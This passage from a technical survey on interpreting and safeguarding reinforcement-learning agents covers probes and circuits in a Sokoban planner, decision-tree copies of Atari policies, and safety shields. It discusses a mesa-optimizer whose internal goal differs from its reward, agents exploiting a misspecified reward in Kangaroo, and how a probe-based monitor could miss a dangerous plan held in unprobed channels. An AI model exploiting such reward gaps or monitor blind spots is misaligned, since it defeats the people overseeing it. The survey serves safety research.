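| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Action changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 0.86 | 49.3% |
| Next box to move | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Agent direction | 0.72 | 7.1% |

The probe for the next box predicts reasonably well but gives almost no control over the agent. An engineer who looked only at the F1 scores could not tell this.

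A low figure in the last column doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information, either. Each edit changes only one square, so the rest of the map still contradicts it, and the agent often resists pushes that would make the level unsolvable. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked, the figure for box direction rose to 82.5%, but the figure for agent direction reached only 20.7%. Bush and colleagues got much higher rates for agent direction, but they edited whole routes at every step in simple levels.

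The layer where probes are most accurate may not be the best place to intervene. In a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move, Bush and colleagues could read box directions slightly more accurately at layer 8 than at layer 6, but interventions on the box's route worked far better at layer 6.

### The mechanism behind the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without a probe. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers per square. A channel is one of those numbers across the whole board, so there are 96 channels in total. The team recognized parts of a route in 59 of them, the path channels. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the agent's success rate dropped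 by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the gap isn't explained by there being more path channels.

With the channels labelled, the researchers could follow the plan through the network's weights:

1. The first weights mark short stretches of path next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights copy a mark from one square to the next in the same direction. Weaker ones let the path turn.
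3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The copying weights carry these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

The same kinds of weights appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Multiplying the copying weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

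Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition of search. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and compare their values. The 2025 study shows that fragments of routes compete based on the strength of their activations. This is a kind of comparison, but a much more limited one than a tree search makes.

Path strength is also an imperfect stand-in for reward. Training penalizes every step, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They regard the DRC as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The difference between its internal standard and the reward is harmless here, but an engineer could not have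 found it by watching the agent choose short routes.

The 2025 study also claims that the earlier probes found a "predictive, not causal" representation. This is fair for the agent's own movements, where writing directly into the channels changed the action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For box movements, the figures are 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

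### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban suits this kind of analysis unusually well, so it matters whether similar results appear elsewhere. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They chose tactical puzzles with one clearly best line of play and replaced parts of the network's activity. Changes at the target squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move it chose, as did switching off a single connection that carries information between squares. The researchers did not identify the network's algorithm, and they tested only one line of play at a time.

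*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so an engineer could decode a good continuation from such a network and still see it play a different move.

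### What a safety engineer could do with this

In principle, a monitor could decode the DRC's map before every move and stop the agent if an arrow led onto a forbidden square. It would have plenty of warning, since the box probe in the 2024 study predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. A probe also reads the network that chooses the agent's moves, rather than a decision-tree copy of it.

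The error rate is still too high for a safety case. At the best layer, Bush and colleagues' one-square probe predicted the right direction for about 92% of the squares that a box would later leave. A monitor that checked one forbidden square once would miss or misread about one push in twelve. It could check again at every step, but the same errors may well repeat. The plan is also least reliable in the first few steps, when a bad push can do the most damage. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded the first five steps of each episode from their probe data because the plan was still forming.

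A monitor is also limited to the concepts that researchers chose to probe, and a plausible choice can be wrong, as the list of future actions was. In the circuit study, 21 of the 96 channels still have no label. If part of a dangerous plan lay in those channels, or in a concept without a probe, the decoded map could look harmless. Researchers also train the probes on ordinary episodes, which contain few examples of the rare failures that a safety engineer most wants to catch.

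Bush and colleagues found the same two concepts in DRCs of other shapes and in a 24-block image network without memory, and they report preliminary evidence from a small version of Pac-Man. All of these agents play on grids and process them with convolutions, so each square corresponds to a particular position in the network. The lidar robot from the first section has no such correspondence. An engineer would have to guess which concepts it plans with and then search all of its activations for them.

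## Turning a policy into a decision tree: Atari Pong

An engineer who can't find a network's concepts among its activations can replace the network with a readable copy. The usual choice is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that each compare one input with a threshold. In Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores when the other misses the ball. One branch of a Pong tree might check whether the ball's height is above 100 and then whether the paddle's height is below 90. If both are true, the action is "up".

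### Copying the network where mistakes are costly

The simplest way to make such a copy is to record the network's games and fit a tree to its moves. But the tree's small errors compound and take it into states that the recording doesn't cover. An older imitation method, DAGGER, fixes this by letting the copy play and labelling the states it reaches with the expert's actions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to this method and called the result VIPER. It repeats four steps:

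1. Play some games and record the states. The network plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in every later round.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best of the trees. The weight of a state s is

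w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return from following the network's policy, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state.

Suppose the ball is flying away from the agent, and the Q-values are 0.50 for up, 0.51 for stay and 0.49 for down. The weight is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.6 for up, −0.8 for stay and −0.9 for down, so the weight is 1.5. If the data contains 95 states of the first kind and 5 of the second, the total weight is 95 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.5 = 9.4. The five urgent states then make up about 80% of the training set instead of 5%.

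Weighting the errors changes which tree scores better. A tree that is wrong in all five urgent states matches the network 95% of the time but has a weighted error of 80%. VIPER instead selects a tree that is wrong in 20 of the quiet states, which returns the ball and has a weighted error of about 4%, even though it matches the network only 80% of the time.

The weight depends only on the worst action, so it can be too high. If up and stay would both return the ball and only down would miss it, the state still gets a large weight, and the tree may use branches to separate two equally good moves. Bastani and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for the weighting, but the proof requires a type of loss function that decision trees don't have, so the weighting is a heuristic for trees.

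The method works well in practice. In the Pong experiment, the network played from screen images and won every game 21–0. The tree received the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of the agent's own paddle. The table shows the smallest tree that reached a given average margin over the opponent. Every question and every final action counts as a node.

| Average margin | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
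|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point requires a VIPER tree six times larger. In cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, a tree with one question and two actions achieved a perfect score. But the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still scored 4% less than the network.

### What the researchers proved about the trees

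Each path through a tree is a short list of inequalities, which solvers handle easily. For the Atari Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the inputs could move from a given state before the chosen action changed. They did this at five random states, in just under three seconds each. For a neural network with the same inputs, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of these states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. These results cover only single decisions at five states. The researchers had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove anything about whole games.

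They therefore wrote a toy version with known equations, in which a wall replaces the opponent. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the agent never loses. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it.

The researchers found two repairs. One adds a question at the top of the tree to select a safer action in that region. The other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the game but not the tree. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the agent never loses. The original network didn't have this fault, so the copying had introduced it. The network may have had other faults, which the researchers had no way to rule out.

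Their cart-pole proofs are narrower. One shows that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. The other concerns stability, meaning that the system returns to its balanced position after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, despite perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers obtained a stable tree by copying a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion, so the stability proof doesn't apply to a policy learned by reinforcement learning.

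### Following the wrong paddle

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made the tree's inputs more meaningful. Their agents, called SCoBots, first list the objects on the screen and their properties, then use this list to compute relations such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small network learns to act on these quantities alone, and VIPER then turns the network into a tree. The stages that pass on only quantities with human names are called concept bottlenecks. On nine Atari games, SCoBots matched or beat image-based networks given the same amount of training.

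The researchers read the Pong tree and found that it chose moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

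To test this interpretation, they made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing. The tree-based agents normally won by about 17 points and the image-based ones by about 16. With the paddle hidden, both dropped to the level of random play, which loses ordinary Pong by about 21 points.

The missing paddle might have confused the network simply because the screen looked unlike anything in training. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the paddle visible but freezing it after the opponent returns the ball, which should make the opponent easier to beat. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on six image-based agents. DQN, the classic deep Q-learning agent, went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, and four others lost by between 13 and 18 points. Only IMPALA, which has a different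 network design, still won, by 6 points instead of 9.

To correct this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible paddle.

Removing a concept helps only when the agent uses the wrong input. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but the agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys, which earned more points. The problem was the reward, so the researchers added a reward for progress towards the baby, and the agent then completed the level.

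### Agents that fail when the game gets easier

Pong was one case among many. Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, most of which make the game easier or change only its appearance. They also asked more than 120 people to practise one game each for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15, and then play a variation of it. On the variations, people's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The agents' scores fell in most of those games, and even IMPALA's fell by more than half in 10 of them.

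In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars, the score of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, fell from 31 to about 8. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys and the coconuts they throw cut its score from 13,525 to zero.

The comparison somewhat favors people, because they always played the variation last and had more practice by then. Removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them, so some drop in the Kangaroo score is unavoidable. But an agent that had learned to rescue the baby would still have scored, and practice doesn't explain why an agent can no longer cross a road when every car is stopped.

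The SCoBots' trees held up better, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes had very little effect on agents that work from object lists, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses. A readable policy can depend on a shortcut as much as an unreadable one, but a person reading it may notice the shortcut and know what to remove.

Researchers have since adopted this kind of test. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates agents for 13 Atari games on HackAtari variations, and *JAXtari* (2026) provides new versions of Atari-style games with rules that researchers can edit directly.

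### Why a heat map did not reveal the shortcut

Before anyone read the Pong tree, researchers had examined Pong agents with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how much the output changes. For Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the agent's play look sensible. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they could not show that the agent was using it as a substitute for the ball.

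Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use such maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. They then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of a game and recomputing the maps.

The first concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks, and the map highlights the tunnel. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting grew weaker on the left and stronger on the right instead of simply moving with it. The highlighting therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which is evidence against reading the map as a sign that the agent aims at tunnels.

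The other two came from Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, but the maps stayed almost the same, so they did not show how the score affected the agent. The maps also seemed to highlight nearby enemies more than distant ones. Measurements showed no consistent relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on the highlighting.

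These tests covered one learning algorithm and two games, so they don't show how often such explanations are wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to find hypotheses and then testing them by experiment. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly compares agents' attention patterns with their scores in altered versions of Breakout. The Pong tree also needed an experiment, but it suggested a much more specific one, because the branch referred to the two paddles and the distance between them.

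### When the tree and the network have different reasons

A tree can reproduce a network's moves without reproducing the reasons for them. The 2018 Pong tree had no information about the opponent's paddle, so it can't have used the shortcut. The network it copied was a deep Q-network playing from images, and later networks of this kind used the shortcut. If the 2018 network did too, its tree won every game by following the ball while the network followed the paddle. An engineer who read the tree to understand the network would then have been wrongly reassured that the network followed the ball.

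The 2024 tree has a similar limitation because it came from a network that worked on concepts, not from the image-based agents. Reading the tree gave the researchers a good guess about those agents, which the modified games confirmed. The limitation disappears if the tree itself plays, but the tree's own errors matter more, as the toy Pong counterexample shows.

### How large a tree people can read

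*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER grows trees too large for a person to work through. This is more true of the whole policy than of a single decision. Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to a depth of 16, so a person can trace any one move through at most 16 comparisons, which is enough to investigate a known mistake. To learn what the agent would do in every situation, they would have to go through hundreds of such paths.

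Better concepts can make trees smaller. A standard tree compares one input at a time, so it needs many branches to approximate "the ball is above the paddle" from two separate heights. If the difference between the heights is an input, the tree needs only one branch. When Delfosse and colleagues removed such relations from the inputs, their trees did worse in six of nine games, while the networks did noticeably worse in only one because they could compute the relations internally.

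Developers can also cut branches after training. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) found that pruning reduces the reward only once the tree becomes too simple. The study measured readability by the number of final actions, and acknowledges that this may not match what people find easy to understand.

### The part that still has to see

Both Pong trees received positions instead of pixels. Delfosse and colleagues used a tool that reads the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. A robot with a camera has no such memory to read, so it would need an object detector, usually another neural network. A proof about the tree would not cover cases where the detector missed the ball.

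The researchers estimated the effect of a worse detector by hiding 5% of the objects at random and shifting the others by a few pixels. The agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents still used a neural network to choose actions, so the result doesn't show that the trees would still work with these errors. A list of objects can also leave out something essential. For example, Ms. Pac-Man takes place in a maze, but the SCoBots have no concept for its walls.

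### Testing whether people understand

User studies are expensive, so researchers often measure interpretability indirectly. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses the time and memory a computer needs to run the policy. It also notes that earlier user studies found decision trees easier to interpret than linear formulas or neural networks. But a computer can run a 769-node tree almost instantly, so low time and memory use is weak evidence that a person could follow the tree.

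Two recent studies test how well people can predict an agent's actions from a readable policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) shows participants an Atari screen and a readable policy, and asks them to work out the agent's next action. Participants also watch pairs of gameplay clips and rate how much they trust each agent. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man, measured how accurately and quickly they inferred its actions over four trials, and then collected a trust rating. It tested only one tree, so it can't show whether another kind of policy would have been easier to follow.

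These tasks measure whether people can apply a rule they are shown. Someone could trace every branch of the Pong tree correctly without realizing that it follows the wrong paddle. Trust ratings are even less informative about safety, because an agent that wins by 17 points looks trustworthy in a clip whether or not it tracks the ball. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also asked people to rate explanations, for teams of agents, in two studies with 20 and 21 participants from university mailing lists. A more useful safety test would be to plant a known shortcut in a policy and count how many readers find it.

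## Blocking unsafe actions and explaining the block: frozen lake, highway and taxiing

Replacing a network with a decision tree introduces new errors, as the toy Pong counterexample showed. Engineers can instead keep the network and add a shield that blocks any action too likely to lead to a violation. The Verona group derived its shield's rule from a planner's past behaviour, but most shields are built from a model of the task, usually an MDP with known transition probabilities. Engineers can use this model to compute how likely a violation is.

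Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace shields to 2015, when Bloem and colleagues introduced them for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues extended shields to reinforcement learning, guaranteeing that the agent never violates the property. Jansen and colleagues relaxed this guarantee in 2020 by letting the agent take a limited amount of risk, which makes shields usable where some risk of an accident is unavoidable.

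### The risk of a state and of an action

The risk of a state s is the lowest probability of a violation within the next h steps that any policy can achieve:

risk(s, h) = min over all policies π of P(violation within h steps, starting in s and following π).

The risk of an action a in that state is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1),

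where the sum runs over all next states s′.

Suppose the robot on its way to the charging station can be in four states: on open floor, beside the pillar, at the station, or in a collision. From open floor, the detour has a 90% chance of taking it to the station and a 10% chance of it sliding beside the pillar. The shortcut always takes it beside the pillar. From there, driving on has an 80% chance of reaching the station and a 20% chance of hitting the pillar. Backing off has a 95% chance of returning it to open floor and a 5% chance of hitting the pillar.

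Value iteration computes the risks in rounds, each of which accounts for one more future step. It starts with a risk of 1 for the collision state and 0 for every other state. Each round then applies the second formula to every action in each state and takes the lowest result as that state's new risk.

| Steps ahead | Detour | Shortcut | Drive on | Back off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
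| 2 | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | 5.48% |
| No limit | 0.55% | 5.52% | 20% | 5.52% |

For three steps, the risk from backing off is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005, or 5.48%, because the robot may slide back to the pillar after it returns to open floor. If the engineer looks too few steps ahead, as in the first row, the shortcut seems harmless because the collision can happen only one step later.

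The user then sets a limit ε on the risk of an action. Rieder and colleagues use the limit to sort states into four classes:

- safe: every action is within the limit
- critical: some actions are within the limit and others exceed it
- dangerous: every action exceeds the limit, but no violation has happened yet
- unsafe: a violation has happened

At a 5% limit, open floor is critical, and the shield blocks the shortcut. The state beside the pillar is dangerous, so the shield allows only the least risky action, backing off. At a 6% limit, open floor is safe and the state beside the pillar is critical.

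This limit applies to each decision separately, and the calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, which a learning agent may not do. With a limit of 6%, the shield lets the robot repeatedly take the shortcut and back off. Each round carries a 5% chance of a collision, so after 14 rounds the robot is more likely than not to have hit the pillar. A limit of zero avoids this problem, because an action without any risk can lead only to states where another risk-free action is available.

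### Masking an action or correcting it

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes these risks once before training and then applies the shield in one of two ways. A pre-shield gives the learning algorithm a mask that marks each action as allowed or blocked, and the agent then chooses among the allowed ones. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if its risk exceeds the limit. The user decides what replaces it, such as a fixed action like braking, the least risky action, or the allowed action with the highest Q-value.

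Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Its benefit is that the agent uses all its attempts on permitted actions. However, the agent never experiences the blocked actions, so its network does not learn to rate them badly, and an engineer who removed the shield after training could not expect the agent to avoid them.

Correcting works with any learning algorithm, but it can bias what the agent learns. Suppose the robot chooses the shortcut, the shield carries out the detour instead, and the robot reaches the station. Unless the training code records the replacement, the algorithm credits the reward to the shortcut. The robot will then choose the shortcut more often, and the shield will have to intervene more often.

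Pranger and Könighofer tested only masking, so their results don't show how large this bias is. In their first test, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10% chance of slipping north or south. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

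In the second test, an opponent patrols the grid and catches the agent if they meet. The model is a game in which the opponent may make any move, and the shield allows no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent. In Rieder and colleagues' tests on a frozen lake with holes, unshielded agents stayed in the safe area near the start and did not learn to finish the task.

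The user must first describe the safety-relevant part of the task in PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic systems, and supply a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. Computing the shield then takes little effort. TempestPy does both of the user's steps automatically for its own grid worlds, but it lists every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. Shields of this kind choose from a finite list of actions, so engineers use other methods to limit continuous controls such as those of an aircraft.

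### Three levels of explanation

A computed shield is usually a lookup table that lists the permitted actions for each state. The table can have hundreds of thousands of entries and does not explain any of them. Replacing it with one large decision tree works poorly because a shield may permit several actions in each state, and the tree needs separate branches for every combination of permitted actions. Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into three levels.

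Suppose a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the driver asks why the car may not keep its speed. The top-level tree classifies the current state as critical because the distance to the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres. A second, local tree covers only the states in that branch and shows that only braking is allowed, because the distance is under 5 metres. The third level shows that if the car kept its speed, it would move to position 5, and from there even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

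To build the third level, the program assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the blocked action, and looks for the most probable runs that begin with that action and end in a violation. It adds runs until their combined probability exceeds the limit. These runs show why the action was blocked, and a user can check them step by step against the model.

On the frozen lake, the agent moves north, south, east or west, and each move has a 5% chance of going in a different direction. The researchers set the risk limit at 0.075. At position (6, 7), the shield blocks the move north, and the third-level tree shows runs that end in a hole, with a total probability of 0.08. The program stops adding runs at that point, so the full risk could be higher. For dangerous states, a local tree gives a short rule, which is to move east if the nearest hole in that direction is far enough away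 and otherwise head for the nearest safe state.

The highway task has two or three lanes, and the car must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles, with no risk allowed. In the taxiing task, an aircraft must stay close to the centreline and within 20° of its direction. The researchers computed a shield for four versions of the highway and two of the taxiway.

| Task | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the top-level tree | Nodes in a local tree (average) |
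|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. To understand one situation, a user needs the top-level tree and one local tree, which together have about 102 nodes for the three-lane highway with variable speed, compared with 555 for the single tree. But in three of the six tasks, the two trees together are slightly larger than the single tree. Local trees also vary in size around the average. On the two-lane highway with variable speed, one has 81 nodes and the others are small. For the largest highway, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes,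 just under 70 nodes for the top-level tree and 36 for the average local tree.

Good concepts matter as much here as they did for the Pong tree. The frozen-lake trees are small because the researchers supplied the distance to the nearest hole as an input. On the largest highway, much of the top-level tree covers special cases, such as moving to the rightmost lane and braking there in time. One more concept could have made the tree much smaller, but defining it would have required more detailed knowledge of the task.

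The taxiing trees show users how slippery ground changes which states are safe. The aircraft steers in steps of 5°. On normal ground, states with a heading error of up to 12° are safe if the aircraft is also far enough from its sideways limit. On slippery ground, where a turn has a 10% chance of adding another 5°, that threshold falls to 7°. The lower threshold makes sense because a single turn that slips can take the aircraft from 10° to the limit of 20°.

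Rieder and colleagues measured how understandable an explanation is by its number of nodes. They left a user study to future work, so nobody has yet shown that drivers or pilots understand these blocks better or respond to them more sensibly. The explanations also cover only the shield, so a user can learn why the car may not change lanes, but not why the network chose to accelerate when braking was also permitted.

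### Computing a trained policy's chance of failure

The same kind of model can answer a different question: how likely is a particular trained agent to fail? A policy π chooses one action in each state, so fixing its choices leaves only chance. The MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model with transition probabilities but no decisions:

P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′).

Probabilistic model checking then computes the exact probability of a violation in this chain. If the robot takes the detour and drives on whenever it slides over to the pillar, it crashes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If it alternates forever between the shortcut and backing off, the probability of a crash is 100%, even though a shield with a 6% limit permits every move. Checking the finished policy would reveal this problem.

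*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied this method to an agent that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, so ordering too many wastes donations and ordering too few endangers patients. The agent observes the day of the week, the pending order and the age of the stock, and orders between 0 and 30 units. COOL-MC starts from the initial state, queries the trained network for its action, adds every state that might follow, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. For the question about running out of platelets, the resulting model had 5,209 states, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model.

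Within 200 steps, or 100 days at two steps per day, the agent had a 2.9% probability of running out of platelets and a 1.1% probability of filling its storage completely. In about half of the cases where it ran out, stock had never dropped below five units beforehand, so a manager watching for low stock would have had no warning.

Gross also computed the optimal policy from the full model. Its probability of running out of blood was about 3 in 10 billion. The true probability may be higher because the model caps daily demand at 20 units, but the trained agent is clearly far from optimal. When the full model is small enough to solve, a blood bank would do better to use the optimal policy. Checking the trained network is more useful for larger problems, where the full model doesn't fit in memory but the part the trained policy reaches does.

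An engineer can also use the chain to test changes without retraining. Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which affected 11.8% of the states. The probability of running out stayed almost the same, at 2.87%. When he removed the network's information about the freshest stock, the probability rose more than elevenfold. These experiments show which inputs and orders matter for safety, although they don't explain how the network combines them.

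All these probabilities are based on demand data from one region of the Netherlands. The 2.9% figure is correct for that data, but it would not apply to a hospital where demand varies more.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A shield has the same weakness, because its guarantee holds only in the model. On Rieder and colleagues' three-lane highway with variable speed, the shield allowed no risk, but the car still crashed a few times during training because the model did not match the simulator exactly.

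An engineer can estimate the probabilities from data, but estimates from small samples are unreliable. If the robot backs off from the pillar 20 times and each attempt has a 5% chance of a collision, there is a 36% chance that no collision occurs. The estimated risk would then be zero, and a shield built on that estimate would treat backing off as harmless.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. They then compute the risk for the worst probabilities within these intervals:

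risk(s) = min over actions a of max over μ of Σ μ(s′) · risk(s′),

where μ stands for any set of transition probabilities that fits the intervals for s and a, and a violation again has a risk of 1. If the robot collides in 5 of 100 attempts to back off, a 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With the other probabilities known, the worst-case risk beside the pillar is then 12.4%. After 500 collisions in 10,000 attempts, it is 6.0%, close to the true 5.5%. The actual method produces wider intervals, because it has to cover all transitions at once with an overall confidence of 95%.

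Their shield also limits the risk of the whole run. It starts with a budget, which is the highest acceptable probability of a violation, and every choice must divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. Suppose the robot knows the true probabilities and starts with a budget of 6%. It may take the shortcut, since the risk beside the pillar is only 5.5%. Backing off uses up 5 percentage points, so if the robot gets back to open floor, its budget is (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 1.1%. That is too little to take the shortcut again, except as a random choice with a probability of about 10%, so the robot can no longer circle the pillar until it crashes.

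The researchers prove that every policy the shield permits stays within the budget, as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. They tested the method on media streaming, a grid world with coloured bombs and a version of Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on simple estimates tended to earn good rewards but often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met that level whenever the researchers could build one. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy could satisfy the requirement. With more samples, rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge.

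The measured safety rates are weaker evidence than the proof, because each rate comes from only 15 episodes in each of three training runs. The proof requires the safety-relevant part of the task to have a finite number of states, and the researchers need a simulator from which they can sample every action in every state. They must also know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability of any possible transition. Otherwise, they could never rule out an event that has not yet appeared in the data. Sampling in a simulator avoids thousands of collisions by the real robot, but the intervals then describe the simulator's floor, which may be less slippery than the real one.

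### When an assumption turns out to be false

Wider intervals don't help if the engineer has made a wrong assumption about what can happen at all. In a mine, for example, a controller has to turn on a pump when the water is high and keep it off when there is methane, which the pump could ignite:

□(high water ⇒ next pump)

□(methane ⇒ next ¬pump)

The engineer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other, and the shield has no permitted action left.

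Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, let the shield correct such assumptions while the agent runs. A checker compares every observed event with the assumptions. When one fails, the system pauses the agent and uses inductive logic programming, the technique with which the Verona group learned its planning rules, to weaken the assumption until it fits what happened. A second program checks whether any controller could still obey all the rules. If not, it produces a counterexample, and the learner weakens the rules as well. In the mine, the first rule becomes

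□(high water ∧ ¬methane ⇒ next pump).

The researchers trained agents in a mine where the original assumption held, then tested them in one where it did not. The reward reflects pumping costs and high water. An agent succeeds if it obeys the repaired rules.

| Controller | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
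| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| Learned agent, no shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| Learned agent, fixed shield | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| Learned agent, self-repairing shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| Constrained reinforcement learning (CPO) | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 |
| Constrained reinforcement learning (PPO-Lagrangian) | 1.00 | 0.01 | −691 |

The fixed shield in this table enforced both rules where it could and allowed any action when the rules conflicted. The two constrained agents learned to obey the rules in training, but their compliance did not carry over to the changed mine. Only the self-repairing shield achieved both full compliance and a reward close to that of the other learned agents.

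A perfect score against the repaired rules doesn't mean the pump does everything the engineer originally asked for, because it now stays off in high water whenever there is methane. That is probably the right choice in a mine, but it doesn't follow from the logic alone. Weakening the methane rule would also have removed the contradiction. The researchers weakened the high-water rule instead because they assumed that pumping in methane is the greater danger. Each repair leaves a readable record of what changed, so a person can at least review the decision.

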